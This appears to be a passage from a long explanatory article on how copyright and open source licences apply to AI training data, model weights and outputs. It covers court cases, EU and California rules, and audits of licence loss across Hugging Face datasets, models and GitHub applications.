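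The MIT licence is less clear, because its notice condition covers "all copies" and has no exemption for private ones. A developer whose cleaning software deletes the licence header from every file might break that condition before training starts. The proposed Contextual Copyleft licence would attach duties to training itself. But under the copyleft licences in use today, most of the dispute is about the weights and outputs.

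### Training copies in the United States

American judges decide fair use case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. Courts call a use that serves a new purpose transformative, and are more likely to find it fair.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case against the company that makes the Claude models, Judge William Alsup held that training on copyrighted books was fair use but that building a library of pirated ones was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. He also accepted that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and it settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million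 books. The settlement covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for the future.

Some authors left the settlement to sue on their own. Their suits include claims that Anthropic removed copyright notices from books and uploaded pieces of them to strangers while downloading. The judge is due to hear Anthropic's motions to dismiss on 17 December 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to pause discovery* (2026). PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026) reports that these authors and Anthropic have agreed to private mediation by 14 June 2027.

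The decision in *Bartz* depended partly on how the company got its copies. This is rarely a problem with open source code, because someone who clones a public repository gets leap.c from a place where its author put it for people to copy.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training Llama, its family of open-weight models, on their books, including copies in Books3, a dataset of pirated books. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it. He ruled for Meta, but wrote that market dilution by competing works would make training without permission unlawful in many circumstances. His ruling binds only those thirteen authors.

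Meta downloaded the books through BitTorrent, a system in which users upload pieces to each other as they download. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* reports that the claims over uploading are the last live part of the case, and that Meta argues any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use. The authors have also asked Chhabria for permission to appeal the training ruling. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports their argument that judges have already disagreed on the question.

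Chhabria's theory of market harm doesn't help most free software authors much. For example, leap.c's author sells nothing and so has no lost sales to prove. The *Jacobsen* court's view that free software authors still have an economic interest might help, but no court has yet applied it to AI training.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* may be more useful to them. Ross Intelligence built a search engine for lawyers that competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Ross's contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions that answered it well or badly. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, Westlaw's short summaries of points of law. The district court found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

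Ross's engine showed users only passages from court opinions, which are free of copyright, and never a headnote, so the infringement lay entirely in the training copies. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled that this copying was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, writes for the court that Ross hoped to compete directly by using the material for "a highly similar purpose". Ross had also advertised its prices against Westlaw's.

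Ross's model did not generate text, a point the judges stressed, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Lawyers still expect both sides to test the reasoning in the generative AI cases. Ross asked for a rehearing by the full court, as described in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*, but the court refused on 2 December. Ross now plans to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Faisal (2026), *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*.

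Training a general coding model on leap.c and millions of other files looks more like Llama than like Ross, while training a model on one project to sell a replacement for it looks more like Ross. Even then, the project's authors would have to show that the company took something copyright protects. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court over merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Merger matters a great deal for short pieces of code, because almost any programmer who writes a leap-year test will check whether the year divides by 4, 100 and 400, in much the same words.

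The music publishers' suit against Anthropic may be a better guide to generative models, because it covers both training and outputs. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that the publishers want a ruling that Anthropic infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs by copying them in training and in Claude's answers. Anthropic replies that the judge must assess training separately from outputs, that lyrics were a tiny part of the public web text it used, and that its users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces. The parties were due to argue their motions on 21 October 2026.

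### The European exception and its opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Rights holders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, and for material online the directive names machine-readable means as the suitable way to do this. A separate exception for research organisations and cultural institutions has no opt-out, but it doesn't cover computer programs, so a university that trains on leap.c has to rely on the general exception or the GPL.

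An open licence is probably not a reservation. A GPL notice sets out what people may do with the code but contains nothing about mining. So if leap.c's author has done nothing else, an EU developer can copy the file under the exception and disregard the GPL while training.

If she does reserve her rights in a form that crawlers can read, the exception no longer covers her file and the developer needs a licence. But it already has one, because the GPL lets it make private copies without conditions. The reservation works against developers who want to train on unlicensed text, but does very little for work already under an open licence. Authors who want to reserve their rights and then allow training in exchange for share-alike duties would therefore need a new licence with terms for training.

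What counts as a reservation is also unsettled. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had copied one of his pictures to check it while building a large public dataset of image links and captions. The agency that hosted the picture had terms of use, written in ordinary English, that banned automated programs. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled for LAION and held that software could not be expected to read such a ban in 2021, when LAION made its copy.

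### What the AI Act still requires of open-weight providers

The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Providers of open source models get a partial exemption. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information packs for companies that build on the model, as long as the licence lets people use, change and share the model, and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The exemption doesn't extend to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation.

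Two copyright duties apply to every provider, with or without the exemption:

- The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect reservations under the text and data mining exception.
- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it trained on, using the European Commission's template.

These duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's preamble applies the copyright policy to models trained outside the EU as well, so that a company can't gain an advantage by training where the rules are looser. It is doubtful how far a preamble can extend copyright law across borders, since American law normally governs copying in Virginia.

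The Act defines open source less strictly than the Open Source Initiative does. A company can publish weights under Apache 2.0, keep its data-processing code secret and still get the exemption. But the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that limit commercial use or require a separate agreement from companies with very many users, so some well-known open-weight models don't qualify.

The programmer who wrote leap.c won't learn much from the required summary. The template covers the main datasets and, for material the provider collected from the web, a list of the largest domains. She might learn that a company crawled GitHub, but not whether it took her file. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, providers are meant to reduce the risk that their models produce infringing output. Those that publish open source models are also meant to warn users in the documentation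 against infringing uses, presumably because they can't control a model that someone else is running.

### Whether the weights contain copies

A company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't distribute the weights, so even if they contained a copy of leap.c, the GPL's duty to supply source code would not apply. An open-weight developer distributes its weights to everyone, so if weights can contain copies, copyleft places a greater burden on that developer than on one that keeps its weights private.

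In the United States, Chhabria rejected a broad version of the idea early in the Llama case. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026) records that he dismissed every claim except the one about copying books for training. He dismissed as "nonsensical" the theory that the Llama models were themselves adaptations of the authors' books. But in August 2024 another judge in the same district let artists pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, contains their work in some form. The U.S. Copyright Office took a middle position in its 2025 report, finding a strong argument that copying the weights infringes where the model has memorised particular works.

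Courts in London and Munich reached opposite results a week apart in November 2025. In the London case, which was also about Stable Diffusion, the picture agency Getty Images sued the model's developer, Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The remaining question was whether people who downloaded the model there were receiving an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as a file, but held that the model was not one because it had never stored or reproduced the photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

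GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts asking for the lyrics had produced them almost word for word. The regional court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this legally counted as reproduction, even though the text existed only as probabilities spread over many weights, because people could get it back out. The court also held that the text and data mining exception did not apply, because it covers copies made to analyse works, and a model that retains the lyrics goes beyond analysis. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment, which was still open to appeal when the court announced it.

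The Munich court also rejected the argument that rights holders had implicitly consented by letting their lyrics appear online. It reasoned that AI training was not a normal use they should have expected. Programmers who chose a licence in 2012 make the same point, but unlike the songwriters, they had given express permission.

The two judgments conflict less than they appear to. Getty didn't argue that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, while GEMA could show that the model reproduced lyrics. A court that followed both would ask whether the model in question can reproduce the work in question. On that approach, the small model that a forum participant trained to recite the 1994 Linux kernel contains a copy of the kernel, and releasing it under the MIT licence breaks the GPL. A large model trained on leap.c only once probably contains no copy of it. Models are more likely to memorise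 files that appear in thousands of repositories, and those files tend to come from the most successful projects.

If the weights do contain leap.c, it isn't clear what the GPL would require. The developer might have to put the entire model under the GPL and publish its source, though what counts as a model's source is uncertain. Or a court might treat the memorised file as a separate work in an "aggregate", like one of two programs on the same disc, and not apply the GPL to the rest of the model. The Wikipedia article could be simpler, because share-alike applies to adaptations. If a model had memorised the article word for word, its developer might only have to give credit and link to the licence. No court has decided either question.

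### Outputs and *Doe v. GitHub*

When a model writes a new leap-year function, the user can publish it without a licence from anyone, because copyright doesn't protect the method. If the model reproduces leap.c instead, the user can put that code into a product only by meeting the GPL's conditions. Ignorance is no defence to infringement in the United States, although the GPL's cure period would probably protect a company that fixed the violation within 30 days of a complaint.

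*Doe v. GitHub* is the main American case on open source licences and AI. Programmers who had published code on GitHub sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over two coding tools, Copilot and Codex. Their complaint gave examples of Copilot producing "essentially verbatim" copies of their code without the copyright notices or licence terms. On appeal, they relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) rather than an ordinary infringement claim. The DMCA forbids removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name or notice, to enable or hide infringement. It sets damages of at least $2,500 for each violation, and authors can sue without first registering their copyright, which few programmers do.

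Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the DMCA claim for good in 2024 because the programmers had not shown that the tools were likely to produce work identical to theirs, according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* (2024). On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue. But Miller (2026), writing for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, says the tools don't "remove or alter" notices on existing copies, because they "create new works that never contained that information".

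The ruling treats a near-verbatim copy as a new work, which seems odd, but it is narrower than it sounds. The court was interpreting the word "remove" and did not hold that programmers must accept copying. An author whose code comes out of Copilot intact could still register the copyright and sue for infringement. But the ruling takes away an easy way to enforce the notice conditions in permissive licences, and the MIT licence has almost no other conditions to enforce.

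The programmers also claimed that the defendants removed the notices while preparing the training data. The court held that they had forfeited this theory and did not consider it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not made it clear enough that they wanted to pursue it. The Ninth Circuit has therefore not decided whether stripping licence headers from a corpus violates the DMCA. Another plaintiff could raise the theory, but would again face a fair use defence. In the Llama case, Chhabria rejected a claim about notices missing from training copies. He reasoned that the training was fair use, so the missing notices could not have concealed any infringement.

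The appeal did not cover two contract claims, one alleging that the defendants broke the open source licences and the other that GitHub broke its own policies. Both were still before the district court when the Ninth Circuit ruled, with no decision on the merits. If the defendants could lawfully copy the code without relying on the licences, it is hard to see when they agreed to the terms. The programmers may also have to show that their claims go beyond copyright, because federal law overrides state contract claims that merely repeat it. In the Vizio case, a federal judge found that the duty to provide source code did go beyond copyright.

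Open-weight models change who is likely to be responsible for an infringing output. The Munich court held OpenAI liable for the lyrics its chatbot produced, rather than the users who had typed simple prompts, but OpenAI ran that service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computer, and its developer may never know what it produces. An author who found leap.c in a product built on such a model would probably have to pursue the company selling the product.

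### Asahi Linux leaves the MIT licence

In November 2026 Asahi Linux, the project that makes Linux run on Macs with Apple's own chips, announced that it was moving all its code from the MIT licence to version 2 or later of the GPL. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes its reasons. The project said other parties had tried to replace it and make money from Linux on these Macs. In the worst cases they had published unfinished code from contributors' personal repositories without credit, or "lazily rewritten with LLM assistance to obfuscate its origin". The project also blamed AI companies' demand for training data. Slashdot also quotes the news site It's FOSS, which thought this was the first major project to adopt copyleft specifically because of AI-assisted licence laundering.

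Asahi Linux had chosen permissive terms so that other operating systems could use its work, and its *Copyright policy* recommended that contributors also offer whole drivers under a licence such as MIT. Developers of the BSD systems have criticised its move from MIT to the GPL. One of those systems, OpenBSD, depends on Asahi's bootloader (the program that starts the computer) to run on these Macs. Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) mentions a comparison with Wine, a program for running Windows software on Linux, which left the MIT licence for the LGPL in 2002 over similar worries about proprietary versions.

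Asahi can adopt stricter terms without the long search for contributors that VLC and OpenSSL went through, because the MIT licence lets anyone redistribute contributors' code under such terms as long as they keep the notice. But the versions it has already published remain under the MIT licence, and a competitor can keep building on them.

The project said that the MIT licence "explicitly allows this", which is only partly right. Publishing someone's code without credit breaks the MIT licence's one condition, so Asahi could already have complained about that. Copyleft would also stop a company from selling a closed version and make copying easier to spot, at least when the copier complies.

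Whether the GPL applies to an AI rewrite depends on how closely the new code follows the original. If it is close enough to count as an adaptation, the rewriter needs a licence, and the GPL's terms apply to the new version. If it takes only the ideas and facts, no licence can stop it. The second case is a particular problem for Asahi, because much of a driver's value is knowledge of how the hardware behaves, and Apple doesn't document its chips for outsiders. OSnews' *the great license washing has begun* describes the AI rewrite of chardet as feeling like a violation, but the LGPL did not prevent it.

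Asahi Linux is trying to keep its code out of other people's work. It also forbids AI-generated contributions, partly on copyright grounds, to keep other people's code out of its own. The GPL gives it no more control over training than the MIT licence did, because a developer can copy the drivers into a private corpus under either licence.

In March 2026, a Linux kernel developer raised a similar threat, worrying that somebody might use AI to rewrite the kernel and release it on more permissive terms. Hansen, in *Re: LLM based rewrites* (2026), left the law aside and pointed out that whoever did this would start with an enormous body of code and almost nobody to maintain it. Asahi has far fewer people than the kernel, so a well-funded competitor could match its workforce much more easily.

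## Whether licence terms survive from dataset to application

If a court ruled that share-alike terms bind models trained on Wikipedia, people who build on such a model could comply only if they knew that its training data included Wikipedia. Free software usually comes with its licence terms in a file at the top of the repository. Researchers who looked for an equivalent in AI have found very little. Their audits are good evidence that records go missing, but weaker evidence that anyone has broken a licence.

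Most of these audits start from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. A publisher there writes a description page, called a model card, and can pick a licence from a list. The site shows the chosen licence as a tag. Developers who use the model usually keep their own code on GitHub. A programmer's terms have to survive three steps: into a dataset, from the dataset into a model, and from the model into an application.

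The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that audits AI datasets, did some of the early work on dataset licences. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), the project found many datasets with no explicit licence documentation, and permissive labels that didn't match the underlying sources. Its researchers used the term "licence laundering" for datasets that hosting sites listed under looser terms than their creators had intended.

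### Labels without licence texts

Jewitt and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada asked whether datasets, models and applications labelled with permissive licences include the documents that those licences require people to pass on. From the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, they kept those with at least one like and the models these were based on. They traced each model back to its declared datasets and forward to Python programs on GitHub that load it. This produced 124,278 chains, each linking one dataset, one model and one application, so a popular dataset can appear in thousands of chains.

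The main test covered only chains in which all three items were labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts, scanned the files most likely to contain licence information. An item passed if ScanCode found at least 90% of the licence's wording and at least one copyright notice.

| Items with a permissive label | Number | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
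|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GitHub applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. The team checked 462 items from the 15 most-followed verified organisations in the sample, and seven passed. Twelve of the 15 included no licence text with anything they had published. Google's BERT, a widely used language model, came with the Apache text but no statement of who held the copyright.

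Some software also has incomplete or missing licence information. Jewitt and colleagues cite a study by Wu and others that found incomplete licence information for 14.9% of packages on Maven, the main Java registry, 13.4% on PyPI (Python) and 7.3% on npm (JavaScript). They also cite a study that found no licence file in 34% of GitHub repositories. These studies used different tests, so only the rough size of the gap is meaningful.

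The way the sample was selected also inflates the 74.2% for applications. A model or dataset entered the sample because its publisher had picked a tag, whereas an application entered because ScanCode had found a permissive licence in its files, so an application with no licence information could hardly have qualified. Across the paper's whole corpus, which gives a fairer comparison, 39.8% of applications lacked a licence file, against 93.4% of models and 96.5% of datasets.

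That is still a very large gap, and the two sites' designs probably explain much of it. GitHub shows visitors a list of files, and programmers expect to see a licence among them. Hugging Face shows visitors the model card, and 97% of the models and datasets on the site have their licence information there. Under the site's policy, uploaders should include the licence file too, but nobody enforces this.

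The legal effect of a missing licence text is less certain. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the permission and its conditions are in the text, so a tag alone leaves the grant ambiguous, and reuse may fall back under ordinary copyright. But a publisher who picks "MIT" from a list has named one short, well-known document. Most people would take that as permission on those terms, and it would be odd for the publisher to sue somebody who relied on it. MIT's duty to include the notice falls on people who copy the work, so an owner who leaves it out of their own repository hasn't breached the licence. Apache-2.0 requires people to keep the notices a work already contains, so that requirement has no effect if the work contains none.

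A missing licence text is mostly a problem for downstream users. If another developer's model is labelled MIT but comes without the licence text, a company that ships it in a product has no notice to copy and may not know whom to credit.

### Books3

A complete licence text does not show that the person who attached it had the right to do so. The best-known example is Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik. It circulated under an MIT label although the books' owners had given no permission. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT, a financial model, among the models trained on it. The developers offered these models on their own terms, which did not indicate where the books had come from.

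In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents copyright holders, forced the dataset's withdrawal to stop AI from becoming "an opportunity to launder copyright infringement". The withdrawal did not affect models that developers had already trained on the books. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, which a judge approved in July 2026, shows how expensive it can be for a developer not to check where its data came from.

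In free software terms, whoever put the MIT label on Books3 made a false sign-off. The audits could miss this kind of false label. If the publisher had added the MIT text and a copyright line, Books3 would have passed the test that 97.7% of permissively labelled datasets failed.

### One model and its 21 datasets

The July 2026 audit followed licence labels along 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, covering 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. Jewitt and colleagues sorted the licences into groups such as permissive, copyleft, share-alike, and machine learning licences that restrict what people may use a model for. They then looked for two kinds of laundering, in which an item with no declared licence leads to one with a definite licence, or a licence of one type is replaced by a different type.

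One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can search text by meaning. It has an Apache-2.0 licence label, and 1,656 applications on GitHub use it. Its publisher declares 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence, three have share-alike terms and nine have other terms.

Full copyright applies by default to the nine unlicensed datasets, so the people who trained MiniLM needed an exception such as fair use. If they had one, the missing licences make no difference. Otherwise, the Apache label doesn't help a company that wants to put the model into a search product, because the people who trained it couldn't pass on permission they had never been given.

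The three share-alike datasets affect the model's licence only if the weights count as an adaptation of the data. In that case, the model should be under a share-alike licence and the Apache label is wrong.

The lawyer would therefore have to say that the label may be wrong for as many as twelve of the 21 datasets, and that the answer depends on questions courts have not settled. MiniLM produces numbers rather than sentences, so it is unlikely to reproduce anybody's text. But Ross Intelligence lost over its training copies even though its search engine didn't write text either. The company's best argument is that MiniLM, unlike Ross's engine, doesn't obviously compete with the material it learned from.

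Settling the matter by permission instead would mean writing to the owners of nine datasets and then, in many cases, to the people whose writing is in them. Few application developers would do that for a free component. Most will never learn that the question exists, because they see only the "Apache-2.0" licence.

### Chains with a gap in them

Like MiniLM's chain, 62.3% of the chains in the July audit included at least one item with no declared licence. When the dataset had no declared licence, the model declared one in 88.8% of chains. About a quarter of chains with a licensed model ended in an application with no licence.

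The most-used tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounts for 89.5% of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset led to a licensed model, so the 62.3% doesn't mean that nearly two thirds of developers are careless. ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs on which researchers have trained vision models for years, declares no licence. In the sample it led to 243 models, 208 of them with a definite licence, and through them to 1,709 applications. The Pile and BookCorpus, two text collections, have similar numbers. The count also includes items that their publishers tagged "other", some of which probably have terms that the researchers couldn't classify.

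Because of this concentration, sorting out the terms of a fairly small number of datasets would correct a large part of the record. That may not be possible, though. ImageNet's photographs, for example, came from many people, and whoever maintains the collection can license the compilation without having the right to license the pictures.

### Share-alike and the permissive default

The other 87,639 chains had a declared licence at every step, and 37.5% of them lost at least one type of licence. Share-alike terms were lost especially often. Of the 15,678 chains whose dataset had them, only 739 (4.7%) still had them at the application. Wikipedia, which Hugging Face lists under both a copyleft and a share-alike licence, was the starting dataset for 4,849 chains, and 86 of them kept both. Permissive terms survived in 95.1% of cases.

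The 95.1% probably mostly reflects developers' habit of choosing permissive licences, rather than respect for the dataset's terms. In an earlier study by the same team, about nine in ten of the licences counted in GitHub repositories were permissive, so a developer who never looked at the dataset's terms would match a permissive dataset about nine times out of ten. Jewitt and colleagues note that a type of licence can vanish at the model and reappear at the application by coincidence. The share-alike figure has the same weakness, so some of the 739 applications may have kept the terms by accident.

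Dropping a share-alike label doesn't always breach the licence, because an application that calls a model trained on Wikipedia is rarely an adaptation of Wikipedia in any ordinary sense. The audit's share-alike group also includes software licences such as the LGPL, so an MIT application built on an LGPL component could fully comply with the LGPL and still be counted as laundering.

The step from dataset to model is better evidence. Only 0.9% of copyleft labels survived it, and permissive labels replaced 93.1%. If Creative Commons is right that share-alike extends to models, many publishers have put the wrong licence on their models. If courts find that weights usually contain no copy or adaptation, those publishers have done nothing unlawful, but people who shared their writing on condition that others share alike have still lost the benefit they expected.

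### Do applications relicense the models they use?

The earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), checked 362,424 links between models and GitHub projects and reported that 35.5% violated the model's licence, mostly because the application had a permissive licence.

The researchers wrote their own table of compatible licences to decide what counted as a violation. They also applied two existing tables to their data. A European Union table gave a violation rate of 3.2%, and one from an earlier academic study gave 1.1%. The researchers attribute the gap between these rates and their own to machine learning licences, such as those of Llama and StarCoder, which the older tables were not built to handle. They read these licences as requiring every application that uses the model to include its terms. Applications that used such a model under a permissive licence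 made up 84.9% of all violations. Without them the rate would be about 5%, so most of the headline rate depends on how one reads a single family of licences.

It also depends on whether the application distributes the model. The team searched for Python code that loads a model by name. Typically, such a program has the user's computer download the weights from Hugging Face, so the programmer distributes no copy of the model. The MIT licence on the program covers only the program, and the model stays under the terms on its own page. A company that bundles the weights with its product does have to pass on their terms. The study doesn't separate the two situations.

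The same objection applies to a finding from February 2026. Jewitt and colleagues followed 2,104 links to applications from the few models that had both a licence text and a copyright notice. Only 121 applications, or 5.75%, contained the notice. But a program that uses an ordinary Python library also often just lists it by name, leaving the notice in the library's own files. Ordinary software might do nearly as badly on this test, and without that comparison it's hard to say how much of the loss is specific to AI. The team also traced 58 links from fully documented datasets to models, and 16 of those models kept the dataset's notice.

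Bundling does happen, and some courts enforce notice requirements. Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2023 decision in Milan which held that breaching the conditions of an old BSD licence ended the permission retroactively, so that selling the software became infringement.

Losing the label does the most practical harm where a licence restricts use, as StarCoder's does. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 did not carry its terms. People who install such an application see a licence without those restrictions. They can find the restrictions only by looking up the model, which they may not know the application uses.

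The 2025 study suggests that much of this is easy to fix. Under its strict rules, choosing a different licence for the application would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. But if a model's training data forbids commercial use and that condition binds the model, the application's developer cannot remove it by choosing a different licence.

### The models that declare nothing

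All these figures describe the best-documented part of the field. Only 136,890 models on Hugging Face (7.1%) list any training dataset, and both 2026 audits covered only those models and models based on them. Jewitt and colleagues say they can't tell whether publishers who list their datasets are more careful about licences than the rest. The other 93% of models usually have no data licence to trace.

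Even the documented chains may be incomplete, because a model needs only one declared dataset to be included in the sample. If someone fine-tunes a model whose original training data is secret and lists the few thousand examples they added, the chain will look complete although it omits almost all the training text.

The audits also start at the dataset, but many authors' licence terms are lost earlier. If a dataset's builders delete licence headers while cleaning the code, leap.c's notice is gone before any of the measurements begin. The dataset's own label may be a collection licence, which doesn't give the terms of the files inside. Dataset builders can check the terms of each source, as the team behind the Common Pile did, but an audit based on labels can't show which builders did so.

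### What a software company can look up

Suppose the company with the accounting program wants to know whether its product contains GPL code. Its programmers keep a file that lists every library the program needs, with version numbers, because the program won't build without it. Each library has its own list and usually a licence file. A scanner such as FOSSology or Black Duck reads the lists, follows them from library to library and flags any component that would oblige the company to publish its source code. It can also produce a software bill of materials, an inventory of components and their licences that the company can give to its customers.

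AI developers lack most of this. A model runs without a list of its training data, so publishers have no technical reason to keep one, and Hugging Face makes the field optional. An application's use of a model may appear only in a line of code. The chain also spans Hugging Face and GitHub, and no existing scanner follows it from one to the other. Jewitt and colleagues want both sites to show the licences of a model's datasets beside its own and to warn users when they conflict. For MiniLM, the warning would mention nine datasets with no licence and three with share-alike terms, information Hugging Face already has on record.

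### AI bills of materials

The two main formats for software inventories, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have versions for AI. They can represent a chain from dataset to application, but in July 2026 Jewitt and colleagues wrote that "nothing populates them automatically".

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) report running an automatic generator on every Hugging Face model with more than 100 downloads. The tool, from the security organisation OWASP, takes a model's name, reads its card and metadata, and writes an inventory in the CycloneDX format. It produced 97,940 inventories.

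The inventories had every field the format requires, but those fields do little more than identify the model. Fields about its purpose, limitations and safety were often weak or empty. The generator can only rearrange what a publisher has written, and Erfan and colleagues left the gaps unfilled so they could measure them. If a model's card has no information about its training data, an automatic inventory won't either.

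A better approach is to make the record while training the model. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that records the datasets and software used, computes a digital fingerprint of each and signs the result so that later changes are detectable. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that takes facts from developers' existing systems for managing training runs and has a language model write the descriptive parts. In a trial on eight projects, it was accurate on structured fields such as names and settings, but less reliable on prose.

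These tools come closer to a version control log than anything else in AI, because they produce a record as a by-product of the work. But a version control log links each line to a person, while a fingerprint of a corpus identifies one large file. The fingerprint could prove that a developer used a particular version of a dataset, which would have helped after Books3, but it could not show that the dataset contained leap.c under the GPL unless the dataset's builders had kept that information for every file. A company that wants to hide its corpus also has no reason to run such a tool.

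### California's AB 412

Legislators can require disclosures that companies won't make voluntarily. A 2024 California law, AB 2013, makes developers of generative AI publish a "high-level" summary of their training datasets. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026), an analysis of a stricter proposal, points out that such a summary doesn't help an artist find out whether a particular picture was used. The only way to find out is to sue, which few artists can afford.

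AB 412 would have let copyright owners ask. Under the last version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), from 30 June 2026, the process would have gone like this:

1. The owner proves who they are and sends the developer the registration number of one or more works.
2. The developer searches its training datasets and other records with a method that can also find excerpts, cropped pictures and copies in other file formats.
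3. Within 30 days, it sends the owner a list of the works it found.

An owner who got no answer could have sued for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater, with each day of delay counting as a new violation. The developer would first have had 30 days to fix the violation.

California's AB 412 did not become law. The Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. Mullin (2025), in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, welcomed its postponement to the following year on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it without opposition in June 2026, but another committee held it back on 13 August. That ended its chances in the two-year session, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

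The EFF objects that developers couldn't comply with AB 412. Mullin (2026), in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, which Techdirt republished, explains that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works to compare with a corpus. Owners can often register a work without publishing a sample, and software companies do this with secret code. Much online material also lacks reliable ownership information. Mullin expects large companies to hire lawyers and compliance staff, and small developers to give up.

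Mullin wrote this before the June amendments, and the final text addresses part of the objection. Owners would have contacted developers with a registration number, so developers would not have had to work out in advance which documents in their corpus were registered. Secret code remains a problem because the bill did not require owners to send a copy in a form that someone could train on, so a developer might not have known what to search for. It could, however, have asked for other information it reasonably needed.

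Mullin's worry about small developers also still has some force. The bill covered anyone who substantially modifies a model and offers it to Californians for commercial use. A person who fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells access to it would have had to set up a request system, but could have searched only their own few thousand examples. The corpus the owner wants to know about is held by the company that trained the original model. Opponents also argued that federal copyright law overrides a state law of this kind. The committee's staff thought it probably didn't do so expressly, and found no clear test for whether the two conflict.

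The bill's most interesting provision for open-weight AI would have exempted models trained only on datasets that anyone can download free of charge. A developer that released its weights but kept its training data secret would still have had to answer all requests. The exemption was close to the Free Software Foundation's standard, but it required only that the data be public, not that it be openly licensed.

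Most free software authors would have gained little directly, because the bill covered only software registered with the Copyright Office. If leap.c's author had registered her file, she could have learned that a company trained on it, but not whether its GPL notice was still attached. The bill also would not have required the company to pass her terms on to the model's users.

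## Openly licensed training sets and the models built on them

A developer can avoid most of these labelling problems by training only on text whose terms it has checked. That may reduce the model's performance, and few companies will adopt permission rules that leave them with a much weaker model. Since 2023 several groups have built corpora that make it possible to measure the difference in performance.

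### Six collections with different rules

| Corpus | Size | What it admits | What the licence claim rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open License Corpus | 228 billion tokens | Public domain and openly licensed English text, plus Hacker News posts that have no open licence | The terms of the existing corpora it combines |
| KL3M | 580 billion or 1.35 trillion tokens, depending on the count | Almost only government documents, and nothing under share-alike | Mainly the public domain status of those documents |
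| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens in many languages | Public domain and openly licensed text | Source information, without a full licence record for every document |
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens after filtering | Public domain and openly licensed text, mostly English, and nothing written by a language model | Licence information from the rights holder, with checks by hand |
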